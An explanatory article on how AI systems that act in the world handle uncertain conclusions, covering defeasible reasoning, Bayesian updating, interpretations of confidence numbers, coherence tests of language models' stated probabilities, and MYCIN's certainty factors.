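# Degrees of certainty and uncertain conclusions in AI systems that act in the world

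## Why a system that acts must draw uncertain conclusions

An uncertain conclusion is one that may be false even though the evidence for it is good. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in the world depend on such conclusions almost constantly. For example, a driverless car has no proof when it concludes that the lane ahead is open, and neither does a program that repairs software when it concludes that the fault is in a particular file and starts editing it. Computer scientists call such a system an agent, meaning that it chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Many agents also attach a confidence number to a conclusion, such as 0.9 for "the lane is open", to mark how sure they are of it.

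The problem is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts that Aristotle gave deduction the central place in science but held that everyday practical matters rest on generalisations that are true only "for the most part". AI researchers ran into the same problem in the 1960s, when they tried to write common sense as sentences of logic and have a program deduce what to do.

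### Deduction and everyday inference

In a valid deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. If every door on this floor is locked, and this is a door on this floor, then this door is locked. Someone may later discover that a premise was false, but adding premises never stops the conclusion from following.

Logicians call this property monotonicity. John McCarthy defines it in *Circumscription*, an early paper on how programs might jump to sensible conclusions. If a sentence q follows from a collection of sentences A, and B contains everything in A and more, then q also follows from B. This holds because a proof is a list of sentences, each of them a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. A proof from A uses only premises that B also contains, so it is also a proof from B.

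Anyone who gives up the conclusion of a deduction must also give up a premise, but everyday inference doesn't work this way. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. This person then travels to Australia and sees a black one. They have to give up the conclusion, but every premise is still true, because the swans they saw back home really were white. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, and they call the new information that removes the justification a defeater.

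Spelling out all the exceptions in the premises might turn the second kind of reasoning into the first, depending on where the uncertainty comes from.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some uncertainty comes from the senses. In another of Pollock's examples, a wall looks grey, so it is reasonable to conclude that it is grey, but the wall is actually white and the light is dim. A robot's camera can mislead it in the same way, even with a perfect lens, because the light that reaches the camera depends on the lighting as well as the wall's colour. Real sensors also add random error.

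Other facts never reach the system's sensors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, issued two recalls in November 2026, one of which came after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly hid the officer. The car could only infer any signal the officer gave during that time.

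Rules about actions also have exceptions. In McCarthy's example, a rowboat can get you across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. Anyone can think of another condition, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply. McCarthy called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagined a solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. Shown the proper solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The wording of the puzzle doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

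Better premises will not make deduction work, because the list of exceptions is long and includes cases that nobody has met yet or may even be able to imagine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for the laws of nature. McCarthy's alternative was to have the program assume that nothing prevents the use of the boat except what follows from the facts it has. If someone then mentions a leak, the program can no longer conclude that the boat is usable. A rule that supports a conclusion in normal cases but allows exceptions is called a default.

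A conclusion can also become outdated. Pollock asks the reader to imagine standing in a courtyard between two clock towers and reporting whether the clocks agree. You read 2:45 on one, turn round, read 2:45 on the other, and answer yes. Because you never saw both at once, you had to assume that the first clock did not jump while your back was turned. Pollock argues that nobody could have learned from experience alone that things tend to keep their properties. To observe this, you have to recognise them as the same things from one moment to the next, and you recognise them largely by their properties.

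A freeway lane that was open last week may be a construction zone tonight, and assuming that it is still open can be dangerous. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, whatever their causes, and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the recall appears to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

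Other agents are perhaps the hardest source of uncertainty, because a system has to infer what they intend. Police in California sometimes hold back freeway traffic with a rolling road block, in which a patrol car switches on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that crews ahead can clear debris or an accident. A Waymo car caught behind one tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Mack Hogan remembers not recognising the manoeuvre the first time, but staying behind the patrol car after inferring that an officer who swerves with lights flashing probably doesn't want to be passed. Hogan also describes a harder case, in which the person waving traffic through a red light is not a police officer.

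These sources need different remedies. A better camera helps with the grey wall but hardly at all with the rowboat. The failures occur when a normal presumption is wrong, and they do not show that acting on uncertain conclusions is a bad policy. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Hogan finds the cars adept in normal conditions.

### Waiting for certainty

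An agent designed to do nothing until it is certain still affects the world while it waits. For example, a self-driving car that stops in an intersection until it is sure how to proceed obstructs other drivers.

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed how waiting for confirmation can disrupt traffic. It cut electricity to nearly a third of the city and put traffic lights out along major roads. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request a confirmation check before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports more bluntly that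 the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking other taxis.

The request was sensible for any single car, because it causes a short delay and a wrong guess at an intersection can do far more harm. But the protocol did not allow for one event making many cars uncertain at once, with no increase in the capacity to answer their requests. Waymo had set up the protocol in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages.

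In response, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross such intersections more decisively. The dark signal looks the same as before, but the information that the whole district has lost power gives a car better grounds for treating the intersection as a four-way stop, and less reason to ask for help.

In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Luis Rosa (2026) notes that people do not want AI systems to jump to conclusions or to stay unsure about matters that the available information settles. Rosa's example is an animal outside a cave. If it can only believe outright that there is a predator inside or that there is none, it will either never check or risk being eaten. An animal that can be unsure does better. Rosa also distinguishes uncertainty in a system's data from uncertainty in the system itself. For example, a self-driving car's data may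 leave open whether a lane is closed while the car drives as though the matter were settled.

Which error to risk depends on the consequences of each. Waymo has chosen to stay off the freeways for now, and it loses trips as a result.

### One door and two sensor readings

A system can use probability to hold a conclusion with less than full certainty. It assigns each claim a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and the numbers for a claim and its denial add up to 1. The lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Probabilistic Robotics* introduce the method with a robot in front of a door. The robot doesn't know whether the door is open, so it starts by assigning 0.5 to open and 0.5 to closed. Its sensor then returns a reading that occurs with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.3 when it is closed.

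Among 200 such doors, 100 open and 100 closed, the reading would occur at 60 of the open ones and 30 of the closed ones. Open doors account for 60 of these 90 readings, so the robot's new probability that the door is open is 60/90, or about 0.667.

The calculation has a general form. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A once we take B as given:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

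From this definition follows Bayes' rule, here with z for the reading:

P(open | z) = P(z | open) × P(open) / P(z)

The denominator, P(z), is the overall chance of getting the reading, whether the door is open or closed, which is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and 0.30/0.45 is again 0.667. The probability before the evidence, 0.5, is called the prior, and the probability after it, 0.667, is called the posterior.

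Bayes' rule is useful because it lets the robot calculate P(open | z), the probability that a door is open given the sensor reading z, from P(z | open), the probability of that reading when the door is open. An engineer can estimate P(z | open) by parking the robot in front of an open door a thousand times and counting how often the reading appears. Testing the sensor alone can't provide P(open | z), because it also depends on how often doors in the building are open. People easily confuse the two probabilities. Here P(z | open) is 0.6 and P(open | z) is 0.667, close enough to hide the mistake, but if only one door in a hundred were open, the same reading would make P(open | z) about 0.02.

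Now the robot takes a second reading, of a kind that occurs with probability 0.5 if the door is open and 0.6 if it is closed. The old posterior serves as the new prior:

P(open | both readings) = (0.5 × 0.667) / (0.5 × 0.667 + 0.6 × 0.333) = 0.625

The second reading lowered the probability that the door is open, even though half of all open doors would produce it, because a closed door is more likely to produce it. The first reading was twice as likely with an open door as with a closed one, so it doubled the odds that the door is open from 1:1 to 2:1. The second was only five-sixths as likely with an open door as with a closed one, so it reduced the odds to 5:3. The robot would have reached the same odds if the readings had come in the opposite order.

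The arithmetic assumes that the two readings are independent, given whether the door is open. Suppose the robot had got the first reading twice. If the errors are independent, the odds double again to 4:1, and the probability rises to 0.8. If glare produced the first reading and then produces it again, the repeat adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.667. The example also assumes that nobody moves the door. If there is a one in ten chance that someone has since opened or shut it, the probability of 0.625 falls to 0.6 before any new reading arrives.

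Rounding a high probability up to 1 can prevent a robot from correcting a mistake. If it starts with a probability of exactly 1 that a door is "open", that probability stays at 1 after every reading an open door could produce, however strongly those readings favour "closed". A prior of 0 is just as fixed.

McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace default assumptions, because the possibilities have to be listed before they can be given probabilities. This is easy for a door, which is either open or closed. But people solving McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle don't start with a list that includes bridges and sea monsters and give each a probability. They first picture the normal situation and think of odd possibilities later, if at all. Bayes' rule still applies once the possibilities are listed, but it doesn't supply them. If a car has no hypothesis that corresponds to a rolling road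 block, it can't use flashing lights as evidence for one.

Even in the door example, two questions remain open, and most of the philosophy and engineering of uncertain conclusions tries to answer one of them. The first is what the number means. The 0.625 might be a share of doors, the robot's degree of belief (how strongly it holds the claim to be true), or a measure of how far two readings support a claim, and each would be tested differently. The second is how the number should change with new context. Suppose the robot learns that its sensor is unreliable on glass, and that this door is glass. This changes how much weight both readings deserve, though it isn't evidence that the door is open or closed. The robot could lower its figure slightly, return to 0.5, or withdraw the conclusion until it has better evidence.

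## What a confidence number can mean

Suppose the robot at the door gets the first of its two sensor readings twice, with independent errors, and ends up 0.8 confident that the door is open. That number could mean at least five things, and whether it is correct depends on which one the robot's designers intended.

### Five meanings of 0.8

As a long-run frequency, 0.8 is the share of doors that are open among those that give the robot this pair of readings. Among 200 doors, half of them open, the robot would get these readings at 36 open doors and 9 closed ones, and 36 out of 45 is 0.8. Anyone can check this figure by counting, but it describes one group of doors and may be different for another. Fire doors are usually shut, so a smaller share of the fire doors that give these readings would be open. A fire door belongs to both groups, and counting doesn't settle which share the robot should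 use when it faces one.

A degree of belief is a property of the robot. The robot can believe to degree 0.8 that a door is open even if the door is unlike any other and there are no past cases to count. An observer can discover that degree by watching what the robot does, such as how long a detour it takes to avoid the risk of a closed door. Bayes treated probability as a personal measure of this kind, according to Horvitz and Heckerman's mid-1980s paper *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*. The frequency interpretation became the popular one in the early twentieth century, and Frank Ramsey and others revived the personal one in the 1930s.

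The support that evidence gives a claim doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Given the prior and the sensor's error rates, the two readings support "open" to degree 0.8, even if the robot overlooked the second reading and so believes "open" only to degree 0.667. You can check a degree of support by redoing the calculation.

A number can also measure a change in belief. Some early medical expert systems used certainty factors for this. When evidence E raises the probability of a claim H, the original definition is

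CF(H, E) = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H))

This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. The robot went from 0.5 to 0.8, so its certainty factor is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A certainty factor of 0.8 would have taken it to 0.9. The two kinds of number can differ much more than this. Suppose only one door in a hundred is open. Evidence that is 99 times more likely with an open door than with a closed one is very strong, but it raises the probability only to 0.5. Horvitz and Heckerman trace some of the confusion to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used "degree of confirmation" both for how probable a claim is and for how much evidence changes its probability. Carnap apologised for this in the second edition of his book.

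Finally, 0.8 can be a degree of truth, as when a door is known to be four-fifths open. More evidence would push a degree of belief towards 0 or 1, but it wouldn't change how far the door is open. A narrow robot can drive every time through a door that is known to be four-fifths open. If it drives at doors that each have a 0.8 chance of being open, it will hit about one in five.

### The Dutch book argument

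Frequencies obey the rules of probability automatically. Every door is either open or closed, so the two shares must add up to 1. Nothing forces a robot's degrees of belief to add up this way, but Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that they should. Their argument concerns Dutch books, which the philosopher Hajek defines as sets of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss. According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), such arguments have three premises, and the second is always a mathematical theorem.

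The first premise is that an agent who believes a claim to degree q considers q dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The agent will buy or sell the ticket at that price.

According to the theorem, if the agent's prices break the rules of probability, someone can pick a set of bets at those prices that loses the agent money whatever happens. If the prices obey the rules, no such set of bets exists. Suppose the robot believes "open" to degree 0.6 and "closed" to degree 0.5. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one will pay $1, so the robot loses 10 cents, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the door. If the robot's prices were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from it for 90 cents and collect $1.

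The same method works for other rules. A door that is wide open is open, so "wide open" can't be more probable than "open". If the robot gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the bookmaker sells it the "wide open" ticket for 70 cents and buys the "open" ticket from it for 60 cents, which leaves the robot down 10 cents. If the door is wide open, the payouts cancel. If it is closed, neither ticket pays. If it is only ajar, the robot owes another dollar.

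The third premise is that degrees of belief are irrational if they make a sure loss look acceptable. So an agent's degrees of belief should be coherent, meaning they should follow the rules of probability.

Critics have attacked both premises that aren't theorems. The usual defence of the first is that a degree of belief is a readiness to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses this behavioural interpretation in its example. But an agent can be unsure about a door and have no interest in money. Christensen (2001) calls such definitional links between belief and preference insupportable. The premise also assumes a single price for buying and selling, which Hajek adopts at first and later relaxes. If the robot pays at most 50 cents for "open" and at most 40 cents for "closed", a bookmaker can't get more than 90 cents for the pair. A robot that has already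 bought one ticket for 60 cents might also notice the trap and refuse the other.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects any argument that beliefs are faulty because of the choices they lead to. It makes the same objection to money pumps, which are series of trades that drain money from an agent with circular preferences. One reason to share this doubt is that the agent loses money only if it meets a bookmaker, and most agents never will. The loss may also be small. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an agent that believes a claim and its denial to degree 0.51 each loses two cents on the dollar, although a bookmaker could raise the stakes.

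Christensen repairs the argument by treating the bad bets as a symptom of a faulty valuation. The robot in the example values a pair of tickets at $1.10 when exactly one of them must pay $1, which is a mistake even if no bookmaker turns up to exploit it. This version seems to me to survive most of the objections, because it doesn't depend on the robot actually losing the 10 cents.

Numbers can satisfy this argument and still be inaccurate. An agent that gives 0.99 to "open" and 0.01 to "closed" at every closed door in the building is coherent but always wrong. The argument also applies only to numbers that can serve as prices, so there is nothing wrong with the robot's certainty factors adding up to 0 (0.6 for "open" and −0.6 for "closed").

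### Whether a machine can be uncertain

Talking about a robot's degrees of belief assumes that it has them. If a self-driving car treats an unsettled question as settled, its data are uncertain but the car itself is not. Rosa points out that the reverse also happens, since someone may have conclusive evidence that they can learn Italian and still be unsure that they can.

For Rosa, whether a machine is uncertain depends on how its states affect the rest of the system. The machine doesn't have to be conscious, or even have a mind. If a program stores 0.9 for a claim and then has to judge the claim's denial, the stored number should lead it to assign the denial 0.1 rather than 1.

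The difficult case is a neural network that gives 0.85 to a claim inside a larger system with a rule to treat anything above 0.8 as true. The system then acts on the claim and draws further conclusions from it as if it were certain. Rosa gives the simpler answer that the system isn't uncertain at all, because the 0.85 doesn't function as a state of uncertainty and so doesn't count as one. Rosa rejects the alternative view that the system is uncertain and ignores its own uncertainty. That view would explain what seems wrong with the system, but it is hard to say when a whole system inherits the uncertainty of a part. For example, a system might contain one network that is certain and another that isn't, with a rule to follow the certain one.

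On this account, adding a confidence number to one component doesn't by itself make an agent uncertain. Much depends on what happens to the 0.85 after the system passes the threshold. If the system keeps the number and uses it later, for example to check again before a step it can't undo, the number helps make the agent uncertain.

Some uncertainty has no number. Rosa describes a pupil, Maria, who knows that there are eight planets but not what they are. When the teacher asks which is the largest, Maria understands the question and is uncertain about the answer, but she can't give Jupiter a probability because she has never heard of it.

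### Three ways to get a number from a language model

Researchers often write that a language model is, say, 75% confident of something. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that they generally mean this literally. They attribute to the model confidence in claims about the world, not only in which word comes next. Many also say they want honest models, and a model could produce useful numbers without being honest, by imitating a careful person.

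Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of belief. In several experiments, researchers trained a separate network to read a model's internal activity as it processed a sentence, and this network predicted better than chance whether the sentence was true. The activity therefore carries information about truth, but that information need not be a degree of belief.

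Even if models do have degrees of belief, someone has to measure them. Keeling and Street describe three methods, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researcher asks whether the claim is true or false and reads off the probability of "True".
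- **A stated number.** The researcher asks how confident the model is, and it writes "75%".
- **Agreement between repeated answers.** The researcher asks 100 times who directed the film. If 95 answers name Fincher, the confidence number is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40%.

A stated number is partly due to chance, because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities and might write a different number on another try. Repeating the question helps, but the spread of answers depends on temperature, a setting the user chooses. The network gives each token a score x, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to e^(x/T). If "True" has a probability of 0.8 and "False" 0.2 at temperature 1, the same network gives "True" a probability of about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.67 at temperature 2.

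Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 is the natural choice for sampling answers, because developers typically use it in training. But they find no explanation for why the spread of a model's answers should reveal what it believes. A model that has thoroughly learned a common misconception will give the same wrong answer every time and get a confidence score of 100%.

Token probabilities avoid the random draw, but they apply to words, and it is unclear how to derive confidence in a claim from them. Hofweber, Hase and Bansal (2024) are more optimistic. They define a model's strength of belief directly from its next-token probabilities and argue that norms of coherence apply to some models.

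### What stated confidence predicts

An engineer's choice among the three methods matters mainly if they measure different things. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares two of them. A model answered a question and rated its confidence before being told of a second step. It was then shown its answer and had to either commit to it, knowing a fictitious user would see it, or abstain and reply "I don't know".

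Kumaran measured how well each confidence number separated correct answers from wrong ones, and answers the model committed to from those it withheld. For the first comparison, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one. The second compares committed and withheld answers in the same way. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

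The first tests had four models answer two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The models' confidence ratings, given on a labelled scale, predicted the decision to commit better than they predicted correctness. This held for every model on both question sets, with a median difference of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.018. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with scores of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65.

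Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model abstained, with a median score of 0.64, but not whether its answer was correct, at 0.49. This is evidence against the explanation that the rating is a rough estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever the estimate is low. In that case, the rating would predict the decision better than it predicts correctness because the decision depends on it, but what remained should have been noise.

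The test depends on the assumption that token probabilities capture the model's evidence about the answer. They seem to capture it much less well in models that reason at length first, where uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. In four such models, the ratings again predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. But in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two methods, the ratings picked out correct answers better than token probabilities did.

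The internal activity of one model, Gemma 4, supports the same conclusion. A simple classifier read this activity just after the model answered, before it received the question about committing. The classifier predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with a score of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. When Kumaran altered the activity along a direction specific to stated confidence, the model's rate of abstaining changed.

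Stated confidence still carries some information about correctness, and Kumaran doesn't deny that it is a kind of confidence. By Rosa's standard, it is a good candidate for the model's own attitude, because it correlates with what the model does next. But it is a weaker guide to the chance that the answer is right, which is how someone might read "90%". Calibration, meaning how closely such numbers match a model's actual success rate, is a separate question.

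### Coherence within and across conversations

The Dutch book argument offers another test of stated numbers, one that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are bound to fail it because of how they choose words. Take two claims, A and B, that can't both be true, and suppose that the model's token probabilities are split between three sets of estimates, each of them coherent:

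| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Estimates 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Estimates 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A model that always writes its likeliest answer will write 30% for A, 40% for B, and 30% for "A or B". It gives the last figure because two sets of estimates, with a combined weight of 0.6, agree on it. At these prices, the model pays $70 in total for $100 tickets on A and B, and sells a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens, because it must pay out anything it wins on the first two tickets to cover the third. A person with the same uncertainty would average the estimates, which gives coherent probabilities.

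The example works only if no set of estimates has a weight of half or more. It would not apply to a model that worked out the averages before answering and was then almost sure to write them down. Goldstein argues that training pushes models towards spreading their probability more widely, but concedes that the result may not hold within a single conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers.

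Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested both situations in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They asked three models for the probabilities of future events and checked the answers against three requirements, using ten scenarios for each. The probabilities of a claim and its denial should add up to 1, meeting a harder threshold should never be more probable than meeting an easier one, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

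When the questions came in separate conversations, the models' answers broke the requirements in more than half of the scenarios for almost every pairing of model and requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who is not a Democrat would. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. When the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's violations fell to 10% of scenarios, and Gemma 4 had one violation in 30.

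The high rates across conversations should be interpreted with some care. Filbry and colleagues counted even small deviations, so 50% and 55% count the same as the 15% and 80% that Gemma 4 gave to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and to its absence. Because the models drew their answers at random, even asking the identical question twice could produce some violations. Also, not every pair of descriptions is equivalent. Qwen 2.5 gave 70% to courts blocking a set of restrictions on postal ballots and 60% to courts striking them down, which is reasonable if a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Still, none of this explains the Donbass answers very well, because the harder threshold was given a probability 20 points higher than the easier one.

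The improvement within one conversation suggests that the models can apply the rules of probability when the relevant numbers are in the conversation. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models lack a lasting representation shared by all their answers across conversations. This fits Goldstein's concession and raises the possibility that coherent degrees of belief, if any exist, belong to the model in a particular conversation and not to the model in general.

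An agent that spreads a task over many conversations may not see its earlier answers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites findings that language models can lose money to both Dutch books and money pumps, but that intervention can reduce these failures. Filbry and colleagues, who separately tested how models update on new evidence, recommend that AI systems doing science keep an explicit record of their probabilities and carry it from one conversation to the next. Gemini would have had a reason to write 50% for the alternative if its record had already shown 50% for a Democratic victory.

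## Confidence numbers attached to separate rules

Confidence numbers are of little use unless the system can combine them. One early method came from MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to diagnose and treat meningitis and blood infections. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from specialists. It eventually had about 500 rules, most of which had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the rule's evidence should change belief in its conclusion.

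### Why MYCIN's builders gave up probabilities

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who designed the certainty factors, first tried to use probabilities. Their group had experience with DENDRAL, a chemistry program whose rules were all certain. But Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the physicians who supplied rules for MYCIN, a medical program, used words such as "suggests", and that several rules could bear on the same conclusion, some for it and some against.

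Bayes' rule can handle this, but it needs a prior for every disease and, for each disease, the probability of every combination of findings. Twenty yes-or-no findings have more than a million combinations. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) names the lack of adequate data as the main practical difficulty. Many medical programs avoided this problem by assuming that a patient had exactly one of the diseases on a list, and that the findings were independent given the disease. Researchers nicknamed this method "idiot Bayes". In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman explains that these assumptions made such programs practical to build but were often inaccurate.

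Certainty factors seemed to avoid both problems. A physician supplied one number for each rule and did not have to estimate prior probabilities. Some of MYCIN's builders preferred this to a theoretically sounder method that would have required two or more estimates per rule. They also wanted each rule to be an independent piece of knowledge, so that a specialist could add one without revising the others. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the original aim as a simple, uniform formalism that was easy to modify.

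### Chaining and combining rules

MYCIN needed one formula for passing confidence along a chain of rules and another for combining rules that share a conclusion. In a chain, the conclusion of one rule is the condition of the next. If the condition has a certainty factor c and the rule has a certainty factor r, the rule contributes

c × r

to its conclusion, or nothing if c is negative. If a rule has several conditions that must all hold, c is the smallest of their certainty factors.

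When two rules contribute x and y to the same conclusion, the combined certainty factor is

- x + y − xy, if both are positive
- x + y + xy, if both are negative
- (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)), if one is positive and the other negative.

Here is a short diagnosis with invented rules, much simpler than MYCIN's own. The laboratory is certain that a bacterium is gram-positive, meaning that it holds a particular stain, and fairly sure (0.8) that it grows in clumps. One rule gives *Staphylococcus* a certainty factor of 0.75 if the bacterium is gram-positive and grows in clumps. The smaller of the two conditions is 0.8, so this rule contributes 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Another rule contributes 0.5 because the infection began in a surgical wound. Together they give

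0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8

The laboratory evidence removes 0.6 of the doubt and leaves 0.4. The evidence from the wound removes half of that, leaving 0.2, so the certainty factor is 0.8. If a further test counts against *Staphylococcus* with a certainty factor of −0.5, the combined factor falls to (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, so the test exactly cancels the evidence from the wound.

Until about 1977, MYCIN calculated its confidence in a conclusion by subtracting the evidence against it from the evidence for it. Eight or nine favourable rules might raise that confidence to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown. With the revised formula, the same evidence leaves the confidence above 0.99.

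### How well MYCIN did, and how much the numbers mattered

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. The researchers compared ten prescriptions for each case: one from MYCIN, seven from Stanford physicians, one from a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer program had taken part.

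The specialists found MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty averaged 55.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN covered every treatable infection, as did three of the faculty members and the patients' own doctors. Because the best faculty member had 50 acceptable ratings and the study used only ten cases, it is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it prescribed better.

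In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper used the same ten cases to find out how much the exact certainty factors mattered. MYCIN stored them on a scale with 1,000 steps, and Clancey and Cooper rounded the number on every rule to a coarser scale. Buchanan and Shortliffe report the results:

| Values allowed from 0 to 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
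|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |

Even when every rule's confidence number had to be -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. Chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug can work against many organisms.

This robustness is reassuring for a physician, but if four values do nearly as well as a thousand, MYCIN's good prescriptions are only weak evidence that its numbers or formulas were right.

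### A definition that contradicts the formulas

In Shortliffe and Buchanan's original definition, favourable evidence gets the share of the remaining doubt that it removes. Unfavourable evidence gets the share of the claim's probability that it takes away, with a minus sign:

CF(H, E) = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / P(H)

Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that this definition doesn't fit the way MYCIN combined the numbers. Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.4, one finding has a certainty factor of 0.7, and another has −0.5. By the definition, the favourable finding raises the probability to 0.82 and the unfavourable one then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's revised formula gives a combined certainty factor of 0.4 in either order, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64 under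 the definition.

The problem also arises when all the evidence is favourable. The robot at the door raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.667 after its first reading, which is a certainty factor of 0.33. When it got the same reading again, with independent errors, it raised the probability from 0.667 to 0.8, which is a certainty factor of 0.4. So the same reading from the same sensor would need a different certainty factor the second time.

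Heckerman's solution was to keep the combining formula and change the definition. Let λ be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Then define

CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if λ is less than 1.

Under this definition, 0.6 means that the evidence is 2.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and 0.5 means that it is twice as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives 5, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.8. MYCIN's formula for combining rules is then exactly Bayes' rule if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Each of the robot's readings gets 0.5, and two readings combine to 0.75. The formula for chains is only an approximation.

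The certainty factor measures a change in belief, so it shouldn't be used to rank hypotheses that have different priors, but MYCIN used it that way. In Adams's example, some evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. By the original definition, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable disease ranks first. Buchanan and Shortliffe replied that the priors for particular organisms are all small, which makes the certainty factor nearly equal to the posterior. But they acknowledged that MYCIN used the same method for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must have a prior of at least 0.5.

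It's also unclear whether the physicians supplied changes in belief. Heckerman reports that the people who collected the numbers treated them as roughly the probability of the conclusion given the evidence. Some numbers also included a judgement about consequences. For example, MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. That may be good medicine, but a number that combines the probability of an infection with its severity can't be tested as a measure of either.

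### Rules that hold whatever else is known

The independence condition conflicts with the main attraction of rules, the idea that each can be correct on its own. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1988) distinguish two senses in which people called rules modular. Rules are syntactically modular if a programmer can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and semantically modular if the others remain valid after the change. Rules of logic have both properties. For example, if two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, regardless of how you learned that they are parallel or what else you know.

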